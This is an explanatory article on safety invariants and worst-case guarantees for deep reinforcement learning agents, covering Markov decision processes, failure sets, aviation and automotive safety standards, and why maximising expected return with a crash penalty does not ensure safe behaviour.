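# Safety invariants and worst-case guarantees for deep reinforcement learning agents

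## What are deep reinforcement learning agents and safety invariants?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights) chooses the actions. Such programs play Go at a superhuman level and control robots, and developers of autonomous vehicles also use them. A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of every run of a system. For example, a car must never hit anything, or two aircraft in formation must never come within 30 metres of each other. Training aims for a high average reward over many runs, but a single bad run is enough to break an invariant. Comparing the two requires a common mathematical description of a run.

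### States, actions and rewards

The usual description is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The trained system is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is the *environment*. An MDP consists of:

- $S$, the set of states that the environment can be in;
- $S_0$, the states in which a run can start;
- $A$, the actions open to the agent;
- $P(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
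- $R(s,a)$, the reward, a number that follows each action.

Some papers, such as *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021), write the definition with a single starting state. Others, such as *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), allow a set of starting states. A set is more useful for safety because real vehicles do not begin every trip from the same spot at the same speed.

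For example, an agent might control a vehicle driving straight towards a wall. The state consists of the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$. At each step the agent chooses how hard to accelerate or brake, with $b$ the strongest braking available. Over a short time step, the distance shrinks by roughly the speed times the step's length, and the speed changes with the chosen action, perhaps with some randomness if the road has slippery patches. To get the vehicle to pull up at a loading bay quickly, a designer might reward every metre of progress.

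"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. One can always enlarge the state until the assumption holds, if necessary by storing the entire past (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). For example, if the brakes fade as they heat up, $d$ and $v$ no longer suffice to predict the next state, but the designer can include brake temperature as well.

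An agent does not always see the state. If the vehicle uses a camera, the agent has to estimate $d$ and $v$ from an image. An MDP in which the agent cannot observe the state directly is called *partially observable*. On the Atari 2600 games console, a standard test bed for deep reinforcement learning, the state consists of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, but the agent gets only the screen image, which is 210 by 160 pixels. For the vehicle, the simplest assumption is that the agent sees $d$ and $v$ exactly.

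Much of the work on safety comes from control engineering, which describes the same set-up in different terms. Murphy notes that control engineers call the environment the "plant" and the agent the "controller", and that they minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward.

### Policies, traces and the expected return

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can map each state to one action ("at this distance and speed, brake at half strength") or assign a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action in each state.

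Running a policy in an MDP produces a *trace*, the complete record of one run:

$$\tau = s_0\, a_0\, s_1\, a_1\, s_2\, a_2 \dots$$

Every step in it must be one that the MDP allows, so $P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) > 0$ throughout. The vocabulary varies. "Trace" is the word in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, while *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, has "trajectory" for the same thing. The probability of a particular trace is a product with one factor for the start and two for each step:

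$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The agent's designer controls only the factors with $\pi$ in them. The rest belong to the environment.

Each trace also has a score. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the *discounted return* of the trace is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, usually a little below 1. Training tries to make the *expected* return as large as possible:

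$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The expected return is the sum of the returns of all traces that the policy can produce, each weighted by its probability. It summarizes the policy's behaviour over all possible runs in a single number.

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a run has no end. It also favours rewards that come soon. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps and about 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains a little by hurrying. We can also read $\gamma$ as a guess about how long the run will last, with a probability of $1-\gamma$ that it stops at any given step. If a step takes a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. That is short for a vehicle, so designers of driving agents would normally pick a value closer to 1.

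### How a neural network comes to hold a policy

When there are few states, a table is enough. Q-learning, the classic method, keeps one entry for each pair of state and action. Each entry estimates the return that will follow, and the method corrects these estimates as experience comes in. The policy picks the action with the highest entry. But the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory can hold $2^{1024}$ different contents, and even if a game reaches only a tiny fraction of them, no table could list them. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. In the method called DQN (deep Q-network), the network takes in a state and outputs an estimate for each action. At first the weights are arbitrary and the agent plays badly. The program stores each step as a record of state, action, reward and next state. It then draws old records at random and compares the network's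 estimate for the recorded action with a target, which is the reward that followed plus $\gamma$ times the network's best estimate for the next state. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference, lets the agent act some more with the updated network, and repeats this a very large number of times. Other methods, known as policy gradients, do without these estimates and adjust the weights directly to favor actions that led to higher reward.

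Training produces a long list of weights. Correcting the network's output for one state also shifts its output for other states, which is how it can act sensibly in a state that never came up in training. Giacobbe and Kroening note that, in practice, suitably trained networks do seem to generalise well. But no line in the list of weights corresponds to a rule such as "brake when the wall is 20 metres off", whereas a programmer who wrote that rule by hand could point to it. The weights determine an action for every state, including those no one has tried, and the only ways to learn which action are to run the network on that state or to analyse the network mathematically.

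### Safety-critical systems, failure sets and invariants

This hardly matters for a video game, but it does for *safety-critical* systems. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight) defines these as systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment, and gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. The definition doesn't depend on how a system works inside, so a braking controller is safety-critical whether an engineer wrote it or a training run produced it.

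In such systems some outcomes are unacceptable, as opposed to merely costly. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, tie this distinction to the mathematics of the decision problem. What people value goes into the objective, which should be as high as possible. What people need becomes a set of hard constraints, and safety means that the constraints hold at all times. For the vehicle, a quick and comfortable approach belongs in the objective, and not hitting the wall is a constraint. (A designer can of course put a penalty for collisions into the reward, but then collisions are one more term in the average.)

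To state such a constraint, one marks out the *failure set* $F$, the states that the system must never enter. For the vehicle, $F$ contains every state with $d < 0$, where the front bumper would be inside the wall. A vehicle that comes to rest just touching the wall, at $d = 0$, has not failed. There are two common ways to write down a failure set:

- **By inequality.** This is the habit in control engineering. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, require certain functions of the state to stay at or above zero. In their example of two aircraft in formation, the function is the distance between the aircraft minus 30 metres. For the vehicle it is simply $d$.
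- **By label.** A piece of code inspects each state and marks it safe or unsafe. Giacobbe and Kroening did this for 43 properties of Atari games. Some of their labels depend on the game's count of remaining lives, some on the score, and some on pixels of a certain colour in a certain part of the screen.

The label method shows that a condition on states can cover more than a single moment. To tell that a player has just lost a life, the code must compare the current number of lives with the previous one, so the state it inspects has to include some history. As with brake temperature, what the state needs to contain depends on the condition being checked.

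With either method, people must judge what should count as failure, and Giacobbe and Kroening call their own choices "highly subjective". For example, one of their properties for the bowling game treats any throw short of a strike as unsafe, a standard few human players could meet.

A *safety invariant* is then the condition that the state stays outside the failure set, at every step of every trace:

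$$s_t \notin F \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

In the running example, the invariant is that the vehicle never hits the wall. A violation always happens at a definite step, so one finite run is enough to prove that an invariant fails. An agent can satisfy the invariant without being useful, as a vehicle that never leaves its parking place does, so designers also want a high return. The invariant is easier to state than to maintain because braking takes distance. Whether the vehicle can still avoid the wall depends on $d$, $v$ and $b$ together, so proofs usually use a stronger condition, called an inductive invariant, which holds at the next step whenever it holds at the current one.

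### Worst case and average

"Every trace" needs a boundary. No vehicle stays clear of the wall if a lorry shoves it from behind hard enough. Hobbs and colleagues define safety as freedom from conditions that would lead to an unacceptable loss "in a worst-case environment", and the phrase has a precise meaning only once someone has said which environments are in the running. Call that class $E$. Each member $e$ is one complete way in which the environment could behave during a run: where the slippery patches lie, how the brakes respond, what the driver behind does. The worst-case statement about a policy is

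$$\text{for every } s_0 \in S_0,\ \text{every } e \in E \text{ and every } t \ge 0:\quad s_t \notin F$$

and a *worst-case guarantee* is a proof of it. The probabilities have dropped out. An environment behaviour is in the class or it is not, and if it is, the policy has to cope with it however unlikely it may be.

The way randomness is added to an Atari game can change what a worst-case guarantee must cover. With "frame skips", the software repeats each of the agent's actions for three, four or five frames, with equal probability. With "sticky actions", each frame has some chance, often 25%, of repeating the previous action. The two feel much alike to a player, but a frame skip never exceeds five frames, while sticky actions can in principle repeat the same move a hundred times in a row. At 25%, the probability of that is $0.25^{100}$, which is far too small to affect any average score.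 Because it is still above zero, a worst-case guarantee for sticky actions has to cover it.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, give a small driving example in which the worst case changes the right choice of action. A simulated car moves at 1 metre per second near a circular failure set with a radius of 25 centimetres. At any step a disturbance that the agent cannot see may reverse its steering, so that a turn to the right becomes a turn to the left. In the situation they draw, steering right takes the car clear of the circle if the controls work and into it if they reverse. Driving straight is safe either way, since reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. A *robust* decision rule picks the action whose worst outcome is the least bad:

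$$\min_{a \in A}\ \max_{w \in D}\ J(f(s, a, w))$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance, $D$ is the set of possible disturbances, $f$ is the function that gives the next state, and $J$ is now a cost to minimize (in the example, one that is positive inside the failure set). The inner maximum treats the environment as an opponent. This is useful even when the environment isn't hostile, because an action that keeps $J$ low under the worst disturbance in $D$ keeps it at least as low under all the others.

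A good average does not show that an invariant holds. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the vehicle stops 2 metres short of the wall 999 times and hits it once. The average gap at the end of a run is 1.998 metres, but the invariant is false because of the one collision. The expected return $J(\pi)$ is also an average, and so are the scores researchers use to rank Atari agents, as Giacobbe and Kroening point out.

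A worst-case guarantee holds only for the conditions in its class $E$. If $E$ contains only dry asphalt and sound brakes, a proof that the vehicle never hits the wall does not cover rain. Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system should work its *operational design domain*. In aircraft collision avoidance, Bajcsy and Fisac explain, it includes limits on the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is no longer valid when the real system departs significantly from the model behind the proof. But an agent that must allow for implausible disturbances becomes overcautious, and a wide enough class makes the task impossible. If $E$ includes total brake failure, for example, no policy can satisfy the invariant for a vehicle already rolling towards the wall.

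## Why do safety-critical uses need worst-case guarantees?

A worst-case guarantee requires someone to model the environment, and the agent may have to drive more slowly or fly a longer route to stay within the limits of the proof. There are four arguments for seeking a guarantee despite these drawbacks: some losses are irreversible, small risks add up over long use, copies of one network share its faults, and conditions in use differ from those in training. The first two affect how rare failures need to be, and the last two make it hard to know how rare they are.

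### Irreversible losses

An average over runs treats every loss as one that enough gain elsewhere can offset. That is reasonable when a delivery vehicle takes a slow route, because it can make up the time the next day, but no number of punctual deliveries makes up for killing someone. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2023), a paper on monitoring deep reinforcement learning agents, notes that even one violation by an autonomous vehicle can have severe consequences. It adds that an unsafe state is often an end state, so the agent has no later steps to recover.

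This argument applies only to some failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sorts failures of aircraft systems into five classes by their effect. A minor one may cause passengers some physical discomfort, while a catastrophic one causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. Minor failures, such as a stuffy cabin, don't need to be ruled out by proof, so it makes sense to reserve invariants for the most severe classes.

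When a loss is irreversible, there is reason to set a separate limit on how often it may happen, which no amount of reward can justify exceeding. How low that limit should be depends on how much people will use the system. People accept some risk of death on every car journey because they want to get somewhere, so irreversibility alone does not call for a guarantee.

### Exposure

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ at each step, independently of what happened before. The chance that it gets through $n$ steps is

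$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

If an agent acts unsafely with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing $n$ steps safely is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.0001$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this is about 37%. An agent that acts safely 99.99% of the time would therefore fail in most runs of that length, which last less than 17 minutes if each step takes a tenth of a second. For a 99% chance of completing the run safely, $p$ has to be about one in a million.

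The same multiplication applies across a fleet. At one failure per million hours, a single machine has a 99.9% chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure. But 10,000 such machines run for a total of 10 million hours, and the expected number of failures is about ten. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. For an aircraft system at that limit, MathPages, a personal website, calculates a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic failure over the same 10 million hours.

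The formula is a simplification, because real failures cluster. A braking network might handle every approach well except those at dusk, when the camera image is poor. A vehicle used only in the morning would then never fail, while one used in the evening would soon fail, and an hourly rate for the whole fleet would describe neither vehicle. MathPages shows how the choice of unit can mislead. Two aircraft systems have the same failure rate per hour on ten-hour flights, but the hazard per flight grows with flight length for the first system and is constant for the second. On two-hour flights, the second system is therefore five times as dangerous per hour as on ten-hour flights. For the vehicle and the wall, it may be better to count approaches than hours.

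So the tolerable failure rate has to fall as use grows, though it does not have to reach zero. At one failure per billion hours, the fleet of 10,000 would probably see no failures. A developer who could show that a network fails that rarely would have little need for a proof, but showing this is difficult.

### Shared faults

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates through redundancy. If each of two brake circuits fails with probability $10^{-5}$ in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is $10^{-10}$. Copies of one trained network don't fail independently, because they choose the same action when given the same input. If one brakes too late, they all do, so running two copies or taking a vote among three doesn't reduce the failure rate.

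Aviation's "fail-safe" concept already requires designers to assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, so a fault shared by a thousand copies of a network counts as one failure.

Developers can train several networks separately and compare their outputs, which helps catch errors specific to one training run. But networks trained in the same simulator may all share errors caused by its inaccuracies, such as brakes that never fade with heat.

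A shared fault can also cause many failures at once. The first heavy snowfall of the winter can put every vehicle in a city into the same unfamiliar states on the same morning. Human drivers make mistakes in snow too, but they don't all make the same ones. Once engineers have found a fault in a network, they can repair every copy with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers. This is a reason to report near misses quickly, but an update made after an accident can't protect the people who were in it.

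### Changed conditions

A measured failure rate is an average over the conditions $c$ in which someone measured it:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_c P(c)\, P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

Suppose the braking network never fails on a dry road and fails on one approach in 1,000 on a wet one. If 1% of the approaches in training are wet, it fails once in 100,000 approaches. In a rainy month when half of the approaches are wet, the same network fails once in 2,000, which is fifty times as often.

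Shifts like this are normal. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that developers often train agents in simulators and then deploy them in environments whose dynamics change over time. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality, cyber threats and model updates.

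Someone who wants the vehicle to crash is a greater threat than the weather, because they will look for the condition $c$ with the highest $P(\text{failure} \mid c)$ and bring it about, however rare that condition usually is. Aviation's analysis of failure probabilities leaves out such attacks. The FAA's definition of an "external event" includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage.

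A worst-case guarantee does not depend on $P(c)$, so a wet autumn or an opponent cannot weaken it as long as conditions stay within its class $E$. This is the strongest of the four arguments, but the difficulty is now in choosing $E$.

### What limits today's agents

Deep reinforcement learning already controls some physical systems, usually with safeguards that limit the damage from a failure. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published experiments in which a trained network controlled the 19 magnetic coils that shape the plasma in a research fusion reactor in Lausanne. A conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. A discharge in this reactor lasts only seconds, and if the network fails, the researchers lose an experiment.

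The stakes are higher in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In 2023, learned agents, some trained by reinforcement learning, flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over the controls.

Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical deployment as a teaching case. An agent trained in simulation receives live radar and flight-plan data, but it can only recommend clearances. Its policy is also frozen, so the network in operation is the one that engineers examined beforehand. A second network estimates future reward as a signal of confidence, but it comes from the same training as the policy and could be wrong in the same situations.

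Human supervision works only when the supervisor has time to react. A pilot can take over an aircraft that starts to behave oddly at a safe height, but nobody could have checked each of the 10,000 commands the fusion controller issued every second. EASA's conference paper makes the general point that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. When an agent acts too fast for its supervisor, the agent itself or other machinery has to provide the protection.

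Machine learning has so far had much less authority than this in civil aviation. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to runway overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection systems. Such systems inform a crew that still flies the aircraft.

### Failure rates in safety standards

One could argue that worst-case guarantees are too strict a requirement, because safety standards specify how often dangerous failures may happen. The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that it does not anticipate one during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The corresponding figure is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European text, derives it from a tolerable risk of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour from all systems together. Checking a design against that total would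 require analysing every system at once, so the regulators assumed, in their word "arbitrarily", that an aeroplane has about 100 potential failure conditions of this severity, and divided the risk equally among them.

Two other standards apply to ground systems. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety equipment in general and has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, with levels (ASIL) from A to D. The last column of the table applies each rate to the fleet with 10 million hours of use.

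| Standard and level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Expected in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, each catastrophic condition | at most $10^{-9}$ | at most 0.01 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4 (continuous use) | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 0.1 to 1 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 to 10 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 10 to 100 |
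| ISO 26262, ASIL D (random hardware failures) | below $10^{-8}$ | below 0.1 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL B and C (random hardware failures) | below $10^{-7}$ | below 1 |

None of these rates is zero. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is even less strict in absolute terms. Under the Act, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Why, then, should a learned agent have to be safe in every case when a brake valve does not?

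The objection is correct about a system's total risk, but it overlooks that engineers calculating these rates count mainly hardware that breaks at random, such as a valve that sticks or a chip that burns out. The FAA distinguishes a *failure*, where a part stops functioning as intended, from an *error*, which may be a mistake in the requirements, the design or the implementation. In these terms, a network that accelerates towards the wall in some rare state has an error rather than a failure. It is doing exactly what its weights determine, and it will do the same thing whenever that state comes up.

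Aviation deals with errors through *development assurance*, the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting mistakes until there is adequate confidence that no significant ones remain. Engineers check the requirements, trace the code back to them and test it. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) give an example from DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, which requires tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the program. A trained network has no written decisions to test, and Tambon and colleagues conclude that most of the earlier standards do not apply to learned software.

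A learned agent's mistakes are not random hardware failures with a known rate, and the usual methods for finding software mistakes do not suit it. Confirming a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ by testing would take an impractical number of hours. A proof is one way to provide the missing assurance. The standards do not specifically require proof, even for conventional software, so the case for it rests on the lack of good alternatives.

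### How regulators treat reinforcement learning

European aviation has gone furthest in writing guidance but took up reinforcement learning late. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, concentrated on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and left reinforcement learning to a later issue. Even for supervised learning, EASA said it would not at first accept learned components at the two highest levels of development assurance, A and B, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. For unsupervised learning, which works without labels, it would accept only level D, where the consequences of failure are minor.

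The formal rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal on AI trustworthiness. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which does cover reinforcement learning, as well as "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. A concept paper is not binding law, so an applicant with a reinforcement learning agent has a draft of what EASA may expect but no settled route to approval.

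The third issue does give some weight to overall risk. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" that may qualify a system for an assurance level one step lower if it makes operations safer overall. If the summary is right, this never applies to the most catastrophic failures. EASA would then weigh benefits against risks for most functions but not for the worst outcomes, a distinction close to the one in the argument from irreversibility. The same summary reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behaviour of a learned system. Its answer is to state the operational design domain precisely and manage the remaining uncertainty.

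The FAA has taken a different path and is learning from the particular applications that companies bring to it.

Tambon and colleagues found that ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, made no allowance for machine learning. A companion document, ISO/PAS 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which include a network's mistakes, but they found no strict criteria in it for the known weaknesses of learned systems. Zolfagharian and colleagues note that neither document explicitly addresses reinforcement learning. ISO later published ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification on AI in road vehicles.

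### Combining a proof with failure rates

Proofs and failure rates answer different questions, and a safety argument can use both. Suppose someone has proved that the vehicle never hits the wall as long as three assumptions hold: the brakes deliver at least the deceleration $b$, the sensors report distance and speed within a stated error, and the road is no more slippery than a stated limit. A collision then requires at least one assumption to fail, so for any hour of driving

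$$P(\text{collision}) \le P(\text{weak brakes}) + P(\text{bad reading}) + P(\text{slippery road})$$

This holds whether or not the three events are independent. Suppliers can estimate the first two terms from tests of the parts, as the standards expect. Without the proof, there would be a fourth term for the chance that the network chooses a wrong action while everything else is in order, and no supplier has data for that term. Even with the proof, a fault in the computer that runs the network would need its own term.

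This helps little unless the terms are of similar size. Suppose the brakes contribute $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour and the sensors $3 \times 10^{-9}$, but the vehicle meets a road more slippery than the proof assumes once in 100,000 hours. The bound is then about $10^{-5}$ per hour, almost all of it from the road, and better brakes would barely reduce it. The designer could instead prove the invariant for a more slippery road, but the vehicle would have to drive more slowly. If only one hour in a billion falls outside the new limit, the bound drops to $6 \times 10^{-9}$.

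Aviation has combined worst-case and probabilistic reasoning for decades. In the early years, regulators applied the single-fault rule, a worst-case requirement that the aeroplane survive the failure of any one element. The FAA added numerical probabilities in 1982, as systems grew more complex, intending them to supplement engineering judgment rather than replace it.

When nobody can estimate the probability of a failure, the FAA sometimes limits its effect instead. For example, the FAA considers the frequency of aircraft brake failures impossible to determine because the circumstances in which they might occur are so varied. It therefore requires that no single failure in the brake system more than double the braked stopping distance. A similar rule would suit the vehicle and the wall. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, the vehicle needs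 40 metres to stop. If no single brake fault can more than double this distance, a proof that allows 80 metres covers every such fault, however often it occurs.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine learning into a framework, AMLAS-RL, for building such arguments for systems that contain a reinforcement learning agent. Its running example is also a wheeled vehicle, which has to reach a goal without a collision. In any such argument, the term for conditions outside the proof is likely to be the hardest to support. Manufacturers can test brakes and sensors on a bench, but how often a vehicle meets an unexpectedly slippery road depends on where its owner drives.

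## Why does maximising expected return not make an agent safe?

The policy with the highest expected return can still fail, so good training does not remove the need for a proof. A choice between two routes shows how this can happen.

### A shortcut with a rare crash

A delivery vehicle can take a safe route, which returns 100, or a shortcut, which returns 110 because it is quicker. On the shortcut the vehicle crashes with probability $p$, and a crash returns $-C$, where $C$ is a penalty that the designer chooses. The expected return of the shortcut is

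$$110(1-p) - pC$$

which is higher than 100 whenever

$$C < \frac{10}{p} - 110$$

The shortcut has the higher expected return for every $C$ below 9,890 when $p = 0.001$, and for every $C$ below 999,890 when $p = 0.00001$. Below these thresholds, an agent that takes the shortcut on every trip does what its objective requires, because ten extra points on almost every trip outweigh an occasional crash. The invariant is false in both cases, since some possible traces end in a crash.

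A rarer crash therefore needs a larger penalty, so if the penalty stays fixed, making a road safer can lead to more crashes. Suppose $p = 0.001$ and the designer sets $C = 20{,}000$, so the agent takes the safe route and never crashes. The city then resurfaces the shortcut, and the probability of a crash there falls to 0.0001. The threshold rises to 99,890, so after retraining with the same penalty, the agent takes the shortcut and crashes on average once in 10,000 trips.

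Every crash penalty $C$ implies a crash rate that the agent will tolerate, here $10/(C+110)$. With $C = 1{,}000$, the agent takes the shortcut as long as no more than about one trip in 111 ends in a crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommended calculating such "indifference points" and comparing them with the risk that people would accept. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, and most of the reward functions they checked failed this test.

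### Crashes missing from the training data

Suppose the designer knows that $p = 0.00001$ and sets $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, just above the threshold. The agent still has to learn about the penalty from experience. The chance that 10,000 training trips on the shortcut contain no crash is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

So about nine times out of ten, every trip returns 110 and the penalty has no effect on the network's weights. The same would be true if the penalty were a billion instead of a million. At $p = 0.001$, the same number of trips would contain about ten crashes.

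When a crash does occur, the estimate is too low instead. A single crash in 10,000 trips brings the shortcut's average return down to about 10, while its true expected return is just under 100. The return of a single trip has a standard deviation of about 3,160, so it takes about ten million trips to reduce the typical error of the average to one point. A designer can make crashes more common by starting simulated trips close to one, but only if someone already knows which situations are dangerous. There are also proofs that samples cannot establish safety without further assumptions.

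### When a large penalty is enough

A natural response is to make the penalty so large that no shortcut is worth the risk. This works for systems with deterministic dynamics, where each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that for these systems there is always a finite penalty that makes every optimal controller both safe and optimal for the constrained task, which is to earn the most reward without ever failing. Any larger penalty also works.

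The proof divides the states into two groups. The *viability kernel* contains the states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. Outside it are the failed states and the dangerous ones, which have not failed yet but from which failure is certain whatever the agent does. For example, the vehicle that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second is already outside the kernel if it is going that fast 39 metres from the wall. The argument then has three steps:

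1. From a dangerous state, the agent will pay the penalty within some number of steps $T$. Discounting shrinks the penalty by a factor of $\gamma^{T}$ at most, so a larger $C$ lowers the value of every dangerous state without limit.
2. From a state in the kernel, the agent can follow a safe controller and never pay the penalty. The return of that controller does not depend on $C$.
3. At some finite $C$, any action that leaves the kernel is therefore worse than any action that stays inside. An optimal controller stays, and since it never pays the penalty, it simply earns as much reward as a safe controller can.

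A penalty is large enough if it exceeds

$$C^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel, $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for a step that ends outside it, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that stays inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the best safe return from the least favourable state in the kernel.

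Besides deterministic dynamics, the theorem requires that rewards are bounded, runs start inside the kernel, and an optimal controller exists. It also requires a single limit $T$ on how long any controller can delay failure from a dangerous state. Models with finitely many states and actions always have such a limit. Many of the smooth continuous-time models that engineers use do not, because the possible delay can grow without bound as the dangerous state gets closer to the kernel.

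The example of the vehicle and the wall meets the conditions if the brakes always work as specified. Suppose the vehicle only moves forwards, at up to 20 metres per second, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step of a tenth of a second. From any dangerous state it hits the wall within four seconds, even under full braking, so $T = 40$. With the least favourable rewards and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives a threshold of about 52. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is about 743, because a crash 40 steps away is discounted much more heavily. Both thresholds are far below the 999,890 for the shortcut, because every unsafe policy in this model is certain to crash.

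### Why the minimum penalty is usually unknown

The calculation for the vehicle was easy because braking distance has a formula. For most systems, nobody knows the viability kernel accurately. The designer would also need $V_{\min}$, which comes from solving the constrained task, the problem the penalty was supposed to make easier. The designer can use pessimistic guesses for the rewards, as in the example, but still needs a limit on the time to failure.

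Errors in that limit matter because the penalty grows exponentially with it. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. The robot loses reward while it drives to the far end and gains reward while it falls off the edge. If the agent discounts rewards over a time scale of one second, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a one-second fall, about 295 for a five-second fall, and about 44,000 for a ten-second fall.

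The minimum penalty also depends on the task reward. In another of their examples, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward is for reaching a stable orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. If the satellite instead gets a reward of 1 at every step near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the minimum rises to 111, because the satellite can collect this reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. Rewarding the vehicle for every metre of progress causes the same problem, because the vehicle gets the most reward per second when it speeds towards the wall.

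Designers often add such rewards to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 driving publications. Some shaping rewards meant to encourage good driving can make it less safe. For example, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

### What changes with randomness

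When an unsafe policy fails only some of the time, the penalty must outweigh what the policy earns in the runs where it doesn't fail. *Safe Value Functions* does not cover this case, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves a related result for a model of an AI agent under human oversight. A finite penalty is still enough if every unsafe policy fails with probability at least $\eta > 0$, and the required penalty grows in proportion to $1/\eta$. For the shortcut, it grows in proportion to $1/p$.

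If the agent can make the risk as small as it likes, there may be no such $\eta$. Suppose it decides how sharply to cut a corner, on a scale $x$ from 0 to 1. This gains $10x$ points and causes a crash with probability $0.001x^2$, and a crash costs $L$ points in total. The expected gain is

$$10x - 0.001x^2L$$

and for $L$ above 5,000 it is highest at $x = 5{,}000/L$. At $L = 10{,}000$, the vehicle cuts the corner halfway and crashes once in 4,000 trips. At $L = 1{,}000{,}000$, it crashes once in 40 million trips. A larger penalty makes crashes rarer, but no finite penalty brings $x$ to zero.

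*The Weakest Link* (2026), a paper on training language models under worst-case constraints, considers a penalty that grows without bound. In the limit, the optimal policy satisfies the constraint with probability 1, provided that some policy still has a finite value. If no policy does, no method could satisfy the constraint, as with the vehicle whose brakes have failed completely.

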